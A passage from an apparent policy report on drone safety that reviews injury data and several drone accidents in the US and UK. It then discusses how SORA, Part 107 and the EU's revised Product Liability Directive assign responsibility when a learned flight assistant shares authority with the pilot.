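Official figures on drone injuries are limited because Part 107 requires pilots to report serious injuries to the FAA but not minor ones, and doesn't cover recreational flights. An analysis of US hospital records collected by the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated roughly 4,000 emergency visits for drone injuries between 2015 and 2020. Most were cuts, often to the fingers, which suggests that many of the injured were handling the drone. Calculating an injury rate to compare with SORA's target would also require the number of hours flown, which these figures don't include.

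Investigations of single accidents are more informative about automation. In December 2024, a drone from a light show in Orlando, Florida, struck a seven-year-old boy, who then needed heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report described errors in aligning the show and loading its final settings that brought the drones closer to the audience. The drones were flying a programmed route, so there was no pilot command to override.

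Two British accidents in 2019 injured nobody but involved the functions that a safety case for an assistant would rely on. A survey drone in Wallsend lost its automatic position control after a navigation error. The crew didn't recognise in time that it needed manual control, and it drifted in the wind until it hit the roof of a house. At Goodwood, a 95-kilogram racing drone went out of control. Its kill switch had no effect, and the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet before falling near occupied houses.

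No official report appears to describe an injury caused by a learned assistant changing a pilot's command. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few drones carry such assistants and an accident report may not record what the assistant commanded.

### Who answers for a harmful intervention

SORA assigns duties but does not cover legal liability. The operator is responsible for the flight's safety, one remote pilot is in command, and the designer supplies the evidence about the drone. In the United States, Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives that pilot final authority over it.

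These rules fit badly when the agent has half the authority, because the pilot is formally responsible even for movements they tried to prevent. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) describes the general problem of a person being formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. It proposes extending accountability along the whole chain, from the designer to the regulator that approved the operation.

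A reasonable way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm. A designer who never trained or tested the agent with people near the landing pad should answer for that omission. If the operator knew about this limit and sent the drone to a playground anyway, much of the responsibility moves to the operator. The pilot should answer for ignoring a warning or failing to use a working disengage button, but only if there was time to press it. At level III, the authority may have accepted the designer's statement without examining the agent, so approval is weak evidence that the designer took enough care.

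European product law is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove negligence, but will generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. If the product is an assistant, showing this may depend on a record of what the pilot and the assistant each commanded in the last few seconds before the injury.
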